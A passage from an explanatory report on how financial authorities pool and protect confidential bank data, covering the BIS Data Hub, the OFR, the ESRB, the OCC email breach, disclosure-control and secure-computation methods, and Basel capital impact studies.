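| Phase | What each bank reports | Who was to gain access |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from 2013 | Its 50 largest credit exposures, by name, and its total exposures by country and sector | Home supervisors |
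| 2, from 2015 | Its largest funding providers, in two lists of 20 | Home authorities responsible for macroprudential policy |
| 3, planned for 2017 | Its whole balance sheet, broken down by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity | International institutions, in aggregate form only |

The second phase covers funding risks that the first would miss. Suppose 15 banks have lent sensibly to different borrowers but have all borrowed from the same money market fund, which makes very short-term loans. If the fund's investors withdraw their money, all 15 banks have to find new funding in the same week. The FSB (2014) called the lack of information on funding a "substantial data gap".

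The third phase is mainly for questions about whole markets, such as how much banks everywhere have lent against commercial property in one country. According to the IMF and FSB, reporting for this phase had begun in all relevant jurisdictions by the end of 2021.

In 2023 the Hub received data on 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions. Twenty-five were global systemically important banks, more than 80 percent of all such banks, and the other five matter mainly in their own countries. Some of the world's largest banks are missing because their governments don't take part, and China's state banks probably account for most of the gap.

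A list of 50 names can also omit a large borrower. Suppose the fiftieth-largest exposure at each of the 30 banks is $1 billion, and a hedge fund borrows $0.9 billion from each. The fund owes $27 billion but appears on none of the lists. The balance sheet data would include the loans, but only within a total such as lending to non-bank financial firms in the Cayman Islands. An analyst might notice that the total had grown, but would have to ask the 30 banks who the borrowers were.

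### Who sees the reports

Each bank sends its figures to its home authority, which checks them and passes them to the BIS Hub. Only Hub staff can search the data. They combine the figures monthly or quarterly and send standard reports to designated officials at the participating authorities. The reports name the banks. Tissot and Bese Goksu write in *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* that supervisors in different countries had never before regularly shared bank-level data like this for policy analysis.

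The BIS's rules limit the confidential reports to supervisors in the countries where the reporting banks are headquartered. A host country whose banking system is mostly foreign-owned gets nothing from the Hub if none of its own banks reports, even though the data may cover the parents of its largest banks.

A multilateral memorandum of understanding limits the use of the data to purposes such as supervision and macroprudential analysis. Before joining, the authorities assessed one another's secrecy rules, as the EU does before it shares information with other countries. A group of senior supervisors oversees the arrangement. An authority that wants an analysis not in the standard reports needs written consent from the home authorities.

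The IMF and FSB depend on the goodwill of these supervisors. Sharing data with international institutions was one of the Hub's main objectives from the start, but Tissot and Bese Goksu reported in 2017 that the parties were still settling the details. By 2023 the IMF, the FSB and the BIS's own policy staff were receiving aggregated reports. Under the current rules, selected institutions get special reports "from time to time", and only if every participating authority approves. If each of 11 authorities independently had a 95 percent chance of approving a proposal, it would pass only 57 percent of the time. In practice the authorities negotiate, so the veto probably works mainly by keeping anyone from proposing anything controversial.

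This caution is justified because a bank's list of its largest borrowers reveals information about companies and funds that none of the participating authorities may supervise. Countries also disagree about what is secret. Tissot and Bese Goksu note that much of the country and sector data on American banks was already public, while other countries had stricter rules.

The IMF benefits from another body seeing the details, even if it sees only totals itself. The Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics' *Update on the Data Gaps Initiative and the Outcome of the Workshop* (2017) describes a "global aggregator" that receives firm-level data and passes on only the sums. The aggregator can avoid the double counting that comes from adding up national totals.

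### What the Hub costs and achieves

Banks had to rebuild some of their systems to supply the data. In 2015 the IIF, a trade association for large financial firms, welcomed changes to the third template but said that compliance was "still a massive task". Tracy answered that one detailed report would spare banks many separate requests later. He was less certain whether the data would change policy or supervision, calling it "hard to say", but he believed they would.

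There is still little public evidence on this. The IMF and FSB report that German authorities use the data, along with other statistics, to estimate how trouble could spread between banks and to other financial firms. Hsu thought the main benefit came from asking and answering questions, more than from the reports themselves. He may well be right, but the reports are secret, so outsiders cannot identify a crisis that the Hub helped to avert or a warning that its members ignored.

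### The Office of Financial Research

Unlike the Hub, which depends on its members' legal powers, the OFR has its own. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to supply data and analysis to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The OFR's director can subpoena data from a financial company after coordinating with the company's main regulator and finding in writing that the office needs the data. If the company refuses, a federal court can order it to comply.

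The office appears never to have used its subpoena power. A subpoena produces one company's records, in whatever form the company keeps them. To study a market, the office needs comparable records from many firms, preferably every day. Subpoenas could also antagonise the regulators whose cooperation the office depends on. The power may still have been useful as a threat, since firms have more reason to volunteer data that an agency could demand.

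The OFR can also write binding rules on data, and these have mattered much more. The best example concerns repos, the most common securities financing transaction. In a repo, the borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. American authorities could get data on repos that passed through a clearing bank or clearing house. They knew very little about those that dealers arranged privately with clients, even though hedge funds did much of their borrowing this way.

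The office closed this gap in stages. In early 2015 it ran a pilot with the Federal Reserve, in which a few large dealers volunteered data on their private repos. In 2019 it adopted a rule requiring daily data on repos that went through a clearing house. In 2022 it ran another voluntary pilot, in which nine dealers reported their private repos on three days in June.

The second pilot showed that more than 70 percent of the private repos backed by US government bonds had no "haircut", meaning that the lender advanced the bond's full value. A hedge fund that wants to hold $100 million of bonds must put up $2 million of its own money if the haircut is 2 percent, but can borrow the whole amount if there is none. The 70 percent figure somewhat exaggerates the danger, because a dealer often has several offsetting trades with the same fund and asks for security against all of them together. Before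 the pilot, regulators did not know how common such loans were.

In May 2024 the OFR made reporting compulsory for firms with large volumes of private repos. Dealers had to start sending daily trade data in December 2024, and other firms in April 2025. Compulsory reporting began about ten years after the first pilot and 16 years after the failure of Lehman Brothers, which had relied heavily on repos.

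These data are important for understanding a popular hedge fund trade. A fund buys government bonds with money borrowed through repos and sells futures on the same bonds, which are contracts to deliver them later at a fixed price. It earns a small profit from the difference between the two prices, so it borrows heavily to make the trade worthwhile. Hsu said in 2023 that better data had already revealed much about who was making these trades and how, but cautioned that authorities did not yet have full "visibility".

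The office has been less secure than its legal powers suggest. Its director has a six-year term and can testify to Congress without clearing the text with the administration. Fees from large financial firms fund the office, so it does not need an annual appropriation. But it is part of the Treasury, and in 2018 the administration cut its budget by about a quarter and laid off some 40 people. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to cut its funding through that year's budget bill, but dropped the provision after the Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, objected that it did not belong there. It is unclear how much of its staff and budget the office has kept since then.

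### The European Systemic Risk Board

The ESRB has a broader remit than the OFR but much weaker powers. Its main members are central bank governors and the heads of EU supervisory authorities, and the president of the ECB chairs it. It can issue warnings and recommendations, but they are not binding.

Article 15 of EU (2010), the regulation that created the ESRB, requires other authorities to cooperate with the ESRB and provide the information it needs. The ESRB can request data from the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. A 2015 ESRB decision restates the main restriction, that the ESRB should receive this information "as a rule in summary or aggregate form" so that it can't identify individual firms.

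If the ESRB wants data on a particular firm, it must explain why the data are relevant to systemic risk and necessary in current market conditions. It must first consult the relevant supervisory authority, which can send the request back and ask for more justification. This protects confidentiality, but the ESRB might need the firm-level data to justify its request for them. In the earlier example, ten banks had lent a total of 200 to one hedge fund. If the ESRB saw only the total, it could not tell whether there was one borrower or ten.

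The ESRB's access varies by type of data. The EU's 2012 derivatives law lets it search trade repositories directly and see individual contracts. In an August 2024 letter, the ESRB complained that it could get certain detailed data held by the supervisory authorities only through ad hoc requests, which took time to process. It wanted to receive the data automatically. Such delays matter because part of the ESRB's job is to spot crises early. In July 2025 the ESRB asked to be included in the legal framework for sharing data on securitisation, the packaging of loans into securities, because it relied on the supervisory authorities to provide the data.

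An October 2025 law, EU (2025), amended the ESRB's founding regulation and six others. It was meant to simplify reporting through better data sharing, according to the European Parliament's *Amending certain financial services and investment support Regulations* (2025). A&O Shearman's *Better Data Sharing Regulation published in OJ* (2025) also describes it as a way to improve sharing among the EU's financial authorities. It is too early to say whether the ESRB's requests will be handled faster.

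### Mapping the links between banks and funds

The ECB/ESRB's *Financial stability risks from linkages between banks and the non-bank financial intermediation* (2026) is a good example of what pooled data can do. It examines how euro area banks borrow from, lend to and trade with investment funds, insurers and other non-banks. A bank's published accounts don't contain enough detail for this.

The analysts merged several confidential datasets, including supervisory reports, a register of individual loans, and transaction-level data on repos and derivatives. They had to work out what kind of firm was on the other side of each transaction. Banks often misclassified their clients, and sometimes themselves, so the analysts checked the names against public registers and commercial databases and reconciled conflicting entries. They also wanted to identify firms that might be trading with a lot of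 borrowed money, but they mostly lacked data on borrowing, so they used each firm's type of business as a rough guide.

Non-banks provided about 15 percent of the banks' funding, much of it short-term, and claims on non-banks made up about 10 percent of the banks' assets. About a quarter of the banks' credit exposure to non-banks was to firms that might be heavily indebted. Lending to non-banks through repos had more than doubled in four years.

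The most useful result is probably that large euro area banks borrowed dollars through repos, mainly from American money market funds, and lent them to hedge funds, many of them North American funds registered in the Cayman Islands. A bank that borrows $10 billion and lends $10 billion against good bonds looks fairly safe. But if the money market funds suddenly need their cash, the bank may have to call in its loans. The hedge funds would then have to sell bonds, which could lead to a fire sale like the one in the example of the ten banks. Only about 4 percent of dollar repos went through a clearing house, compared with 41 percent of euro repos, so the banks bore most of the risk of a borrower's default.

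The map leaves out detailed data on trades by the banks' subsidiaries outside the euro area, so the analysts could not always tell whether a loan in Frankfurt offset a debt in New York. They also could not establish how much most hedge funds had borrowed. Some of the missing data existed, but there was no central system for sharing them. The EU's insurance authority, for example, has detailed records of which bonds insurers hold, and national authorities have figures on funds. The ECB/ESRB analysts concluded that linking the existing datasets would answer the key questions about bank funding without any new reporting. For funds outside the EU, they wrote that a global effort to collect the data "appears unlikely to be successful at the current juncture".

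### Power, detail and independence

| | International Data Hub | OFR | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | None; home authorities collect the data | Subpoenas and binding rules | None over firms; can request data from other authorities |
| Detail | Largest named counterparties of about 30 banks, plus balance sheets | Individual repo trades, among other data | Totals by default; individual derivatives contracts; other firm-level data if it can justify the request |
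| Who controls it | The supervisors that supply the data | The US Treasury, with some legal protection for the director | Mostly central bankers and supervisors |
| Main users | Those supervisors; other institutions get totals | American regulators; the public gets statistics and research | EU and national authorities; the public gets reports |

Legal power helped the OFR. Nine volunteers were enough to show that loans without haircuts were common, but the office needed a rule to get daily data from all the large dealers. It took years to use that power, and the data collected under the rule still do not show what a hedge fund has borrowed from a bank in Paris that does no reportable business in the United States. The Hub can collect data across borders more easily because each member uses its own powers at home. That is the most realistic model for an international body without legal powers,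 in finance or in AI, but it works only if the members can compel firms to report.

None of the three is fully independent. A supervisor could use its veto to stop the Hub from giving the IMF an analysis that made its banks look weak. The OFR is freer to publish unwelcome findings, but its parent department can cut its staff. The ESRB's members include the heads of authorities whose mistakes it might need to point out. A more independent body might produce franker analysis, but supervisors would probably share less data with it.

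Deutsche Bundesbank, Eurostat and IMF's *Second Phase of the G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2020) recommends starting with a problem that only detailed data can solve, sharing no more than that problem requires, and adding other uses later. The Hub grew roughly this way. Its founders first wanted to know which banks were exposed to the same failing firms, and they asked banks for their whole balance sheets only years later. This probably made it easier for supervisors to trust one another with the data, but it also meant the Hub was still adding basic funding information seven years after the crisis.

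## Protecting pooled data from leaks and re-identification

Secrecy law can punish an official who leaks a bank's file, but it does little to stop a hacker. An authority that pools many banks' confidential data is also a more attractive target than any single bank. Even if nobody breaks in, a reader may be able to work out one bank's figure from a total the authority publishes.

### The Comptroller's email

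The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which hold about two-thirds of American bank assets. Starting around May 2023, an intruder read OCC staff email through an account with administrator privileges. The OCC learned of this only on February 11, 2025, when Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, warned it of unusual activity. The OCC shut down the account the next day. Banking Dive, citing Bloomberg's description of a draft letter to Congress, reported that the intruder had access to roughly 150,000 emails in more than 100 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers.

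In April the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, which it used in examinations. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". The emails do not appear to have become public, and no bank appears to have suffered a run because of them.

JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citi did not, because it had not been emailing classified information, a source told Banking Dive. The banks still had to give examiners the information they requested, but the alternatives to email that advisers suggested to S&P Global Market Intelligence, such as paper and flash drives, were slower.

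The OCC reset all the passwords and other credentials in its Microsoft system. In a letter to bank chief executives, it said it had also asked two security firms to check BankNet, the portal many banks use to send it documents. In February 2026, ten months after that letter, an outside researcher reported a flaw in BankNet and related systems. The OCC (2026) fixed the flaw the next day but kept the systems offline while staff went through months of logs. They concluded that nobody else had got in and that no data had been stolen. This was a much better outcome than in 2025, though the agency was lucky that the person who found the flaw reported it. It is unclear whether the flaw already existed when the security firms checked BankNet.

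The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) shows that the agency scored 4 on a five-level scale of security in an audit for fiscal year 2025, the year it discovered the email breach. Good audit scores are therefore weak evidence that data are safe. The OCC did not begin to align its own controls with the programme its examiners use to assess banks' security until fiscal 2026.

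### Leaving the file at the bank

In July 2026 the three main American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, changed how they handle banks' most sensitive documents. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets a bank point out material it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams, succession plans and the results of penetration tests (simulated attacks on its systems). If the examiners agree, they can read the material at the bank's offices or on its computers, or accept a redacted version. They can still take a copy if their superiors approve.

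The regulators also promised to tell affected banks about a breach within 72 hours, but the 72 hours begin only once an agency has reason to believe a breach has occurred and has identified the affected banks. In 2025 the OCC was still analysing the stolen emails two months after it shut the intruder out. Banks must report their own serious incidents to their regulator within 36 hours.

Bankers welcomed the change, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026), but some want much more. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a framework from the securities industry's trade association, recommends that banks keep control of most sensitive files and let examiners view them. It also recommends that banks describe merger plans only orally or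 with extra protections, and never share penetration test results outside the bank.

SIFMA is right that every extra copy is another chance for a leak. But its members are the firms under examination, and penetration tests are some of the best evidence of how easy a bank is to attack. SIFMA also wants banks' software to record what examiners view, which could show a bank what its examiners suspect. Supervisors also cannot pool files that stay at the banks, so it is hard to add up what ten banks have lent to one hedge fund.

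### How a total gives away a member

Totals are usually, but not always, safer to publish than individual figures. *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information* (Flood, Katz and colleagues, 2013), a working paper from the Office of Financial Research, describes how Mark Flood had earlier identified banks from aggregate figures published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The figures covered 15 large banks to which supervisors had secretly given poor ratings. Flood identified the banks with high accuracy by comparing the figures with public accounts and the rules for setting insurance premiums.

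Statistical offices commonly apply two rules before they publish a total. The first requires a minimum number of contributors, because if there are only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's exactly. The second limits any one firm's share of the total. The table shows why a minimum number is not enough. In each invented case, five firms contribute to a published total of 100, and the second-largest firm subtracts its own figure to estimate the largest firm's.

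| The five firms' figures | Largest firm's share | Second-largest firm's estimate of the largest | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 4, 3, 3 | 60% | At most 70 | 17% |
| 49, 48, 1, 1, 1 | 49% | At most 52 | 6% |
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 30% | At most 75 | 150% |

The second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's figure most closely because it can subtract more of the total than any other rival. In the first case, it subtracts its own 30 from 100 and learns that the largest firm has at most 70, fairly close to the true 60. A rule that no firm may exceed half of the total would prevent publication in this case but allow it in the second, where the estimate is even closer. Some statistical agencies therefore test how accurately one contributor could estimate another's figure.

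An authority that withholds one figure in a table usually has to withhold a second, or readers could find the missing one by subtracting the others from the total. It also has to consider what it has already published. Flood and colleagues give the example of a university that publishes each department's average salary every month. If ten professors earn $100,000 on average, and the average rises to $102,000 when an eleventh joins, the newcomer must earn $122,000.

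Adding a random error to each figure before publication can help prevent re-identification. Under a strict standard called differential privacy, the error must be large enough that any published result is almost as likely with a given contributor's data as without it. The two probabilities must be within a factor of e^ε of each other, where the authority chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, including one contributor can make a result at most about 11 percent more likely. Each further release weakens the guarantee. Ten releases at an ε of 0.1 add up to an ε of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7.

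This works well for statistics on millions of mortgages, but the largest banks have "no crowd big enough to hide in". In the table's first case, removing the largest firm would cut the total from 100 to 40, so adding enough error to hide that firm would make the total useless. Flood and colleagues suggest a weaker standard that hides only changes up to a set amount, say 5. It would completely hide firms smaller than 5 and blur larger firms' figures by roughly that amount. They left open whether this would be enough to protect trade secrets.

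### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

Disclosure rules protect the output of a calculation, but someone still has to collect the inputs. Secure computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result together without showing anyone their own data. Suppose banks A, B and C have exposures of 40, 25 and 35 to the same fund and want to know only the total.

Each bank splits its exposure into three shares. It picks two random numbers from 0 to 999, then chooses a third so that the last three digits of the sum equal its exposure. It keeps one share and privately sends one to each of the other two banks.

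| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's exposure (40) | 312 | 655 | 73 | 1,040 |
| Bank B's exposure (25) | 481 | 90 | 454 | 1,025 |
| Bank C's exposure (35) | 764 | 918 | 353 | 2,035 |
| Column total | 1,557 | 1,663 | 880 | |
| Last three digits, announced | 557 | 663 | 880 | 2,100 |

Each bank then adds up the shares it holds and announces the last three digits of the sum. The announced numbers add up to 2,100, and the last three digits, 100, are the total exposure.

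Bank A has seen two of the others' shares, 481 and 764, but these are random, so it can't infer 25 or 35 from them. It can work out only that B and C have 60 between them, which it could also get by subtracting its own 40 from the total. However, if B and C told each other their figures, they could find A's by subtracting both from the total.

In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Abbe, Khandani and Lo proposed a very similar method for finance, in which each pair of banks exchanges random numbers that cancel out in the final sum. They demonstrated it on 24 years of public figures for the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. They said it would be extremely fast even with several thousand participants, and that banks could also use it to calculate how concentrated a market is.

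The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. For the three banks it is 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.35², or 0.345. But anyone who knows the total and the index can work out that the squares of the three exposures add up to 3,450. Bank A subtracts the square of its own exposure, 1,600, and looks for two numbers that add up to 60 and whose squares add up to 1,850. Only 25 and 35 fit. Bank A doesn't know which bank has which, but it could probably guess. Secure computation therefore needs disclosure rules too, because the results can reveal the banks' exposures even when the cryptography works perfectly.

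### Why supervisors have been slow to adopt it

Flood and colleagues suggested that supervisory colleges use secure computation to track concentration in cross-border markets without sending firms' data abroad. In 2013 they estimated that secure computation took about 10,000 times as long as ordinary calculation, so a sum that normally took milliseconds would take tens of seconds, which is tolerable if it is only run occasionally.

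Other fields had already used secure multiparty computation. In 2008, Danish farmers and the country's only sugar-beet processor used it to find a market price for production contracts without revealing individual bids. An Estonian system combined companies' financial figures for government statistics. In 2017, more than 100 employers in Boston used it to measure pay gaps between men and women. Researchers have also developed more ambitious methods for finance. *Privacy-Preserving Network Analytics* shows how to calculate the network statistics needed for a stress test without any bank revealing its data, even to a central authority.

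Abbe and colleagues expected the financial industry to adopt their method voluntarily and "in short order". Fifteen years later, no bank supervisor appears to use secure computation routinely to measure systemic risk.

Other reasons probably matter more than speed. Supervisors can already demand the data, and if a total looks alarming they want to know which bank is responsible. Secure computation also requires someone to specify the exact calculation in advance, but crises tend to raise questions nobody anticipated. Pooled data also need cleaning. ECB and ESRB analysts mapping links between banks and funds had to correct banks' errors about who their own clients were, which would be very hard if nobody could see the records. The case for secure computation is stronger across borders, where the law may forbid sending the data at all. But the BIS hub already calculates totals for authorities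 that aren't allowed to see the details, and its members seem to trust it.

The method also provides no way to check whether the inputs are true. If Bank B enters 5 instead of 25, the total is 80 and nobody notices. Abbe and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the usual remedies of random examinations and severe penalties. They also argued that banks would have less reason to lie if nobody could see their figures. This is only partly convincing. A bank would no longer need to mislead its competitors, but it might still want a low total to avoid stricter rules, and when there are only a few banks, one bank's lie can change the total a lot.

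If Bank B had to keep an unalterable record of the number it entered, an examiner could later catch the lie by comparing that number with the bank's books. Secure computation can reduce how many people see a bank's data, but this check still requires someone with the legal power to inspect the books.

### Secure research rooms

A secure research room, which can be an office or an online system, lets approved people work on confidential data without taking it away. The US Census Bureau and the Internal Revenue Service have used such rooms, and the Bundesbank lets outside researchers study German bank data at secure workstations in Frankfurt.

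Typically, a researcher describes her project to the authority, which approves it and has her sign a confidentiality agreement. She works on the authority's computer, where codes replace the firms' names and she cannot copy files out. Staff inspect each result before she can take it away. They would probably release an average for 40 banks but withhold a figure based on two banks, or a list of the five largest losses, because each entry on that list is one bank's confidential data.

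The codes do little to hide the biggest firms, because anyone who sees an American bank with more than $4 trillion of assets will recognise JPMorgan. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the researcher keeping her promise and on staff knowing what a result could reveal.

Unlike secure computation, a researcher in such a room can spot an implausible entry, ask what it means and change the question. But the data still sit in one place, where an intruder could steal them, and checking every result takes a lot of staff time. The authority also decides who gets in, and may be tempted to turn away a critic. Readers can't rerun the analysis, but the authority could admit a second, independent team to repeat it.

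## Setting rules from confidential data: quantitative impact studies

Before regulators adopt a new capital rule, they want to know how much capital it would require, and only the banks have the data to work that out. A quantitative impact study collects confidential data from many banks to estimate a draft rule's effects. The Basel Committee used such studies to write its last two sets of capital rules, and it now runs one every six months. The main weakness is that the banks supplying the data have a stake in the results, because they will be subject to the rule.

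### From a draft to a published average

The study behind Basel III, the rules written after the 2008 crisis, took about a year. The Committee published its proposals in December 2009 and its instructions to banks the following February. Each bank filled in a spreadsheet with its capital and risk-weighted assets at the end of 2009, calculated under both the existing rules and the draft. National supervisors questioned the banks about gaps and odd figures, then sent the spreadsheets to the Committee's secretariat without the banks' names.

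In July 2010 the governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee revised the draft, for example by dropping a fivefold multiplier from a proposed charge on derivatives. Most of the banks then completed a shorter spreadsheet to show the effect of the changes. The Basel Committee's *Results of the comprehensive quantitative impact study* (2010) appeared that December, along with the final rules.

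The returns are useful only if someone can add them up. In an earlier round, described on the Basel Committee's *QIS 5* page, banks had to use their own supervisor's copy of the spreadsheet. The supervisor had locked the layout and entered the options its country had chosen where the rules allowed a choice.

The Committee publishes results for two groups. Group 1 banks are internationally active and have more than €3 billion of Tier 1 capital, which can absorb losses while a bank is still operating. Group 2 contains all the others. For most averages, the Committee treats the banks as a single combined bank, so larger banks have more weight. Charts show the median, the quartiles and the extremes. The 2010 study gave no country averages, which would have risked exposing individual banks' data in countries such as Switzerland that supplied only two Group 1 banks.

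### Where the factor of 1.06 came from

Regulators also use these studies for calibration, which means adjusting a formula until it produces the total they want. Suppose three banks must hold a total of 1,000 in capital, and a new formula would require only 943. Dividing 1,000 by 943 gives about 1.06, so multiplying each bank's result by 1.06 brings the total back to about 1,000.

| | Old rule | New formula | New formula × 1.06 | Change from old rule |
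|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 400 | 298 | 316 | −21% |
| Bank B | 350 | 345 | 366 | +5% |
| Bank C | 250 | 300 | 318 | +27% |
| Total | 1,000 | 943 | 1,000 | 0% |

Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004, used this factor. The first Basel rules, from 1988, had given each type of loan a fixed weight. Basel II let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and enter the estimates in the Committee's formulas. The Committee wanted to keep total required capital roughly the same, but late in the negotiations it decided that the formulas should cover only unexpected losses, which lowered the capital they required. Using data from its third impact study, adjusted for this decision, the Committee estimated that banks should multiply their risk-weighted assets for credit risk by 1.06.

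The second decimal place was optimistic. Regulators had criticised the quality of the data that banks supplied for the third study, as Finextra reported.

A single factor also doesn't address the differences between banks. Bank A's requirement still falls by a fifth. The new rule is meant to do this if Bank A's loans really are safer than Bank C's, but it also rewards Bank A if the loans are equally risky and the bank is just more optimistic about them. Regulators can't tell these cases apart from the totals, which are the same in both.

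### The American study that delayed Basel II

American regulators ran into this problem with their own study, QIS-4, which they began in October 2004. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), total required capital at 26 institutions would fall by 15.5 percent, with a drop of 26 percent at the median institution. The study left out the 1.06 factor, but the total would still have fallen by about 10 percent with it included.

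The changes also varied widely by type of loan. Requirements fell by 61 percent for ordinary mortgages and 74 percent for home equity credit lines, but rose by 66 percent for credit cards. A bank typically needed $4,000 of capital for a $100,000 mortgage under the old rules, and would have needed about $1,700 under the new ones, based on the banks' average estimates.

One reason was that the economy was doing well in 2004, and banks' estimates of risk fall in good times. Only a handful of banks had adjusted their estimated losses for a downturn, and many lacked the five to seven years of data that Basel II required. Few banks could identify all the loans that qualified for lower requirements because of collateral or guarantees, which pushed the result up. The regulators could not tell whether the overall result was too high or too low.

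To find out why the banks differed so much, the regulators asked some of them about large loans that several banks had made jointly to the same borrower. The banks assigned very different amounts of capital to the same loans, and some consistently came out lower than others. A similar test on mortgages, using matching credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, also found material differences. The regulators concluded that data and methods explained more of the spread than the riskiness of the loans did. They could do this because they knew which bank had sent each return and could ask it further questions.

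In April 2005 the regulators postponed their draft rules. That November, the FDIC told Congress that all the agencies considered the results unacceptable. Under a plan announced in September, banks would start later, and their capital could fall only by limited amounts during a transition of several years. They would still have to meet the leverage ratio, a minimum ratio of capital to assets that does not depend on banks' estimates of risk. In 2007 Congress's auditor, the GAO, still considered the effect on capital uncertain.

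As a result, American commercial banks entered the financial crisis under the old rules, without the large cut in capital requirements for mortgages. That was a success for the study, although the regulators were worried about the size and spread of the reductions and had not predicted a housing crash.

The Committee's own fifth study found a smaller fall in required capital. It covered 383 banks in 30 countries, according to *Update on Basel II* (Freeland, 2006). Required capital at Group 1 banks fell by 6.8 percent, even with the 1.06 factor included, and restoring the old total would have taken a factor of roughly 1.14. The Basel Committee (2006) kept 1.06 because of "uncertainties in the data", according to the Risk.net report *Basel Committee postpones release of QIS5 data to June*, although it had originally chosen 1.06 despite similar uncertainties.

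In the last part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, the Committee replaced the factor with an output floor. The floor stops a bank's own models from bringing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. Unlike the factor, it mainly affects the banks with the lowest estimates.

### A shortfall of €577 billion

The 2010 study examined how much more capital banks would need. It covered 263 banks from 23 jurisdictions, including 94 in Group 1. The average ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets fell from 11.1 to 5.7 percent for Group 1, and from 10.7 to 7.8 percent for Group 2.

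A reader can roughly reconstruct the larger fall. For every 100 of risk-weighted assets, Group 1 banks started with 11.1 of common equity. The new rules no longer counted certain items, mainly goodwill, which is what a bank paid for acquisitions beyond the value of their identifiable assets. This removed 41.3 percent of Group 1's common equity, leaving 6.5. Risk-weighted assets rose by 23 percent, to 123, which gives a new ratio of about 5.3 percent. The published figure is higher, probably because it covers only the 74 Group 1 banks with complete data, whereas the figure for lost equity covers 87. The Committee warned that leaving out banks with incomplete data made the average ratios look too good.

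The Group 1 banks would have needed another €165 billion to reach the new minimum of 4.5 percent, even though their average was above it, because a surplus at one bank doesn't cover a shortfall at another. To reach 7 percent, which includes an extra buffer, they would have needed €577 billion, compared with combined profits of €209 billion in 2009. The size of that shortfall helps explain why the governors gave banks until 2019 to build up the full buffer.

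Banks closed much of the gap sooner. A later Basel Committee study estimated end-2011 shortfalls of €11.9 billion and €374.1 billion, though for a somewhat different group of banks. The 2010 study had assumed that banks would not retain profits, issue shares or sell risky assets in response to the rules. This avoided guessing how banks would respond, but it means that the €577 billion measured the gap on one date, not the cost of the rules.

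### The monitoring reports of 2025 and 2026

The Committee now uses the same method to track how far banks are from meeting the final Basel III rules. The table shows its estimates of how much those rules, once fully in force, would raise the Tier 1 capital that Group 1 banks must hold.

| Report | Date of the data | Group 1 banks in the sample | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, as revised | December 2024 | 116 | 2.8% |
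| March 2026 | June 2025 | 101 | 1.7% |
| September 2026 | December 2025 | 106 | 2.2% |

The sample sizes for the first and last reports come from Investment Executive's *Global banks bolster capital positions* and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Banche*. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026), published in March, attributes the fall to 1.7 percent to progress in adopting the rules, since a rule already in force adds nothing more to the figure. Alves (2026), in *Basileia III*, attributes the rise to 2.2 percent mainly to a larger sample. The combined assets of the banks in the sample rose from €58.9 trillion to €69.2 trillion in six months, far more than banks normally grow in that time.

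Changes in the sample can matter even more for smaller groups. The estimate for global systemically important banks was 0.4 percent in the March report. *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) gives a figure of 1.8 percent from the next report. The sixfold jump in the title implies a starting point of about 0.3 percent, so the Committee has probably revised its earlier estimate.

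Some errors also get through. The Basel Committee (2025) republished its October report in November after one jurisdiction corrected its data, which changed the average for all Group 1 banks. The Committee disclosed the correction openly, but readers of the October version had no way to spot the mistake.

### An American fight over data nobody could see

In July 2023 American regulators proposed their version of the final Basel III rules, which they estimated would raise large banks' common equity requirements by about 16 percent. They based the estimate partly on data that banks had submitted in confidence for the Basel monitoring exercise. That September, banking trade associations demanded that the regulators publish their evidence and propose the rules again.

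The banks had a legal argument, because American agencies must let the public comment on a proposed rule, and a federal appeals court held in 1973 that this includes a chance to criticise the data behind it. They also had tactical reasons to complain, since they opposed the rule and had supplied some of the secret data. But each bank had seen only its own return, and the public had seen none.

In October 2023 the regulators extended the comment period and began collecting more data from the affected banks. A year after the trade associations' letter, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined changes that would have roughly halved the increase for the largest banks. It is unclear how much the argument about data contributed, because the banks were also lobbying hard against the proposal on other grounds. The regulators never adopted the 2023 version.

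The Basel Committee's March 2026 report, by contrast, estimates that the final rules would lower Tier 1 requirements for Group 1 banks in the Americas by 1.7 percent. The Committee's figure covers other countries, a later date and a broader kind of capital than the earlier figure, and it also takes account of leverage requirements. An outsider can't work out how much of the gap each difference explains.

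### Do banks exaggerate?

Suppose the three banks in the calibration example want a lower requirement. They report that the new formula gives 980, when it really gives 943. The regulator then chooses a factor of 1.02 instead of 1.06, and the banks end up with a requirement of 962 instead of 1,000.

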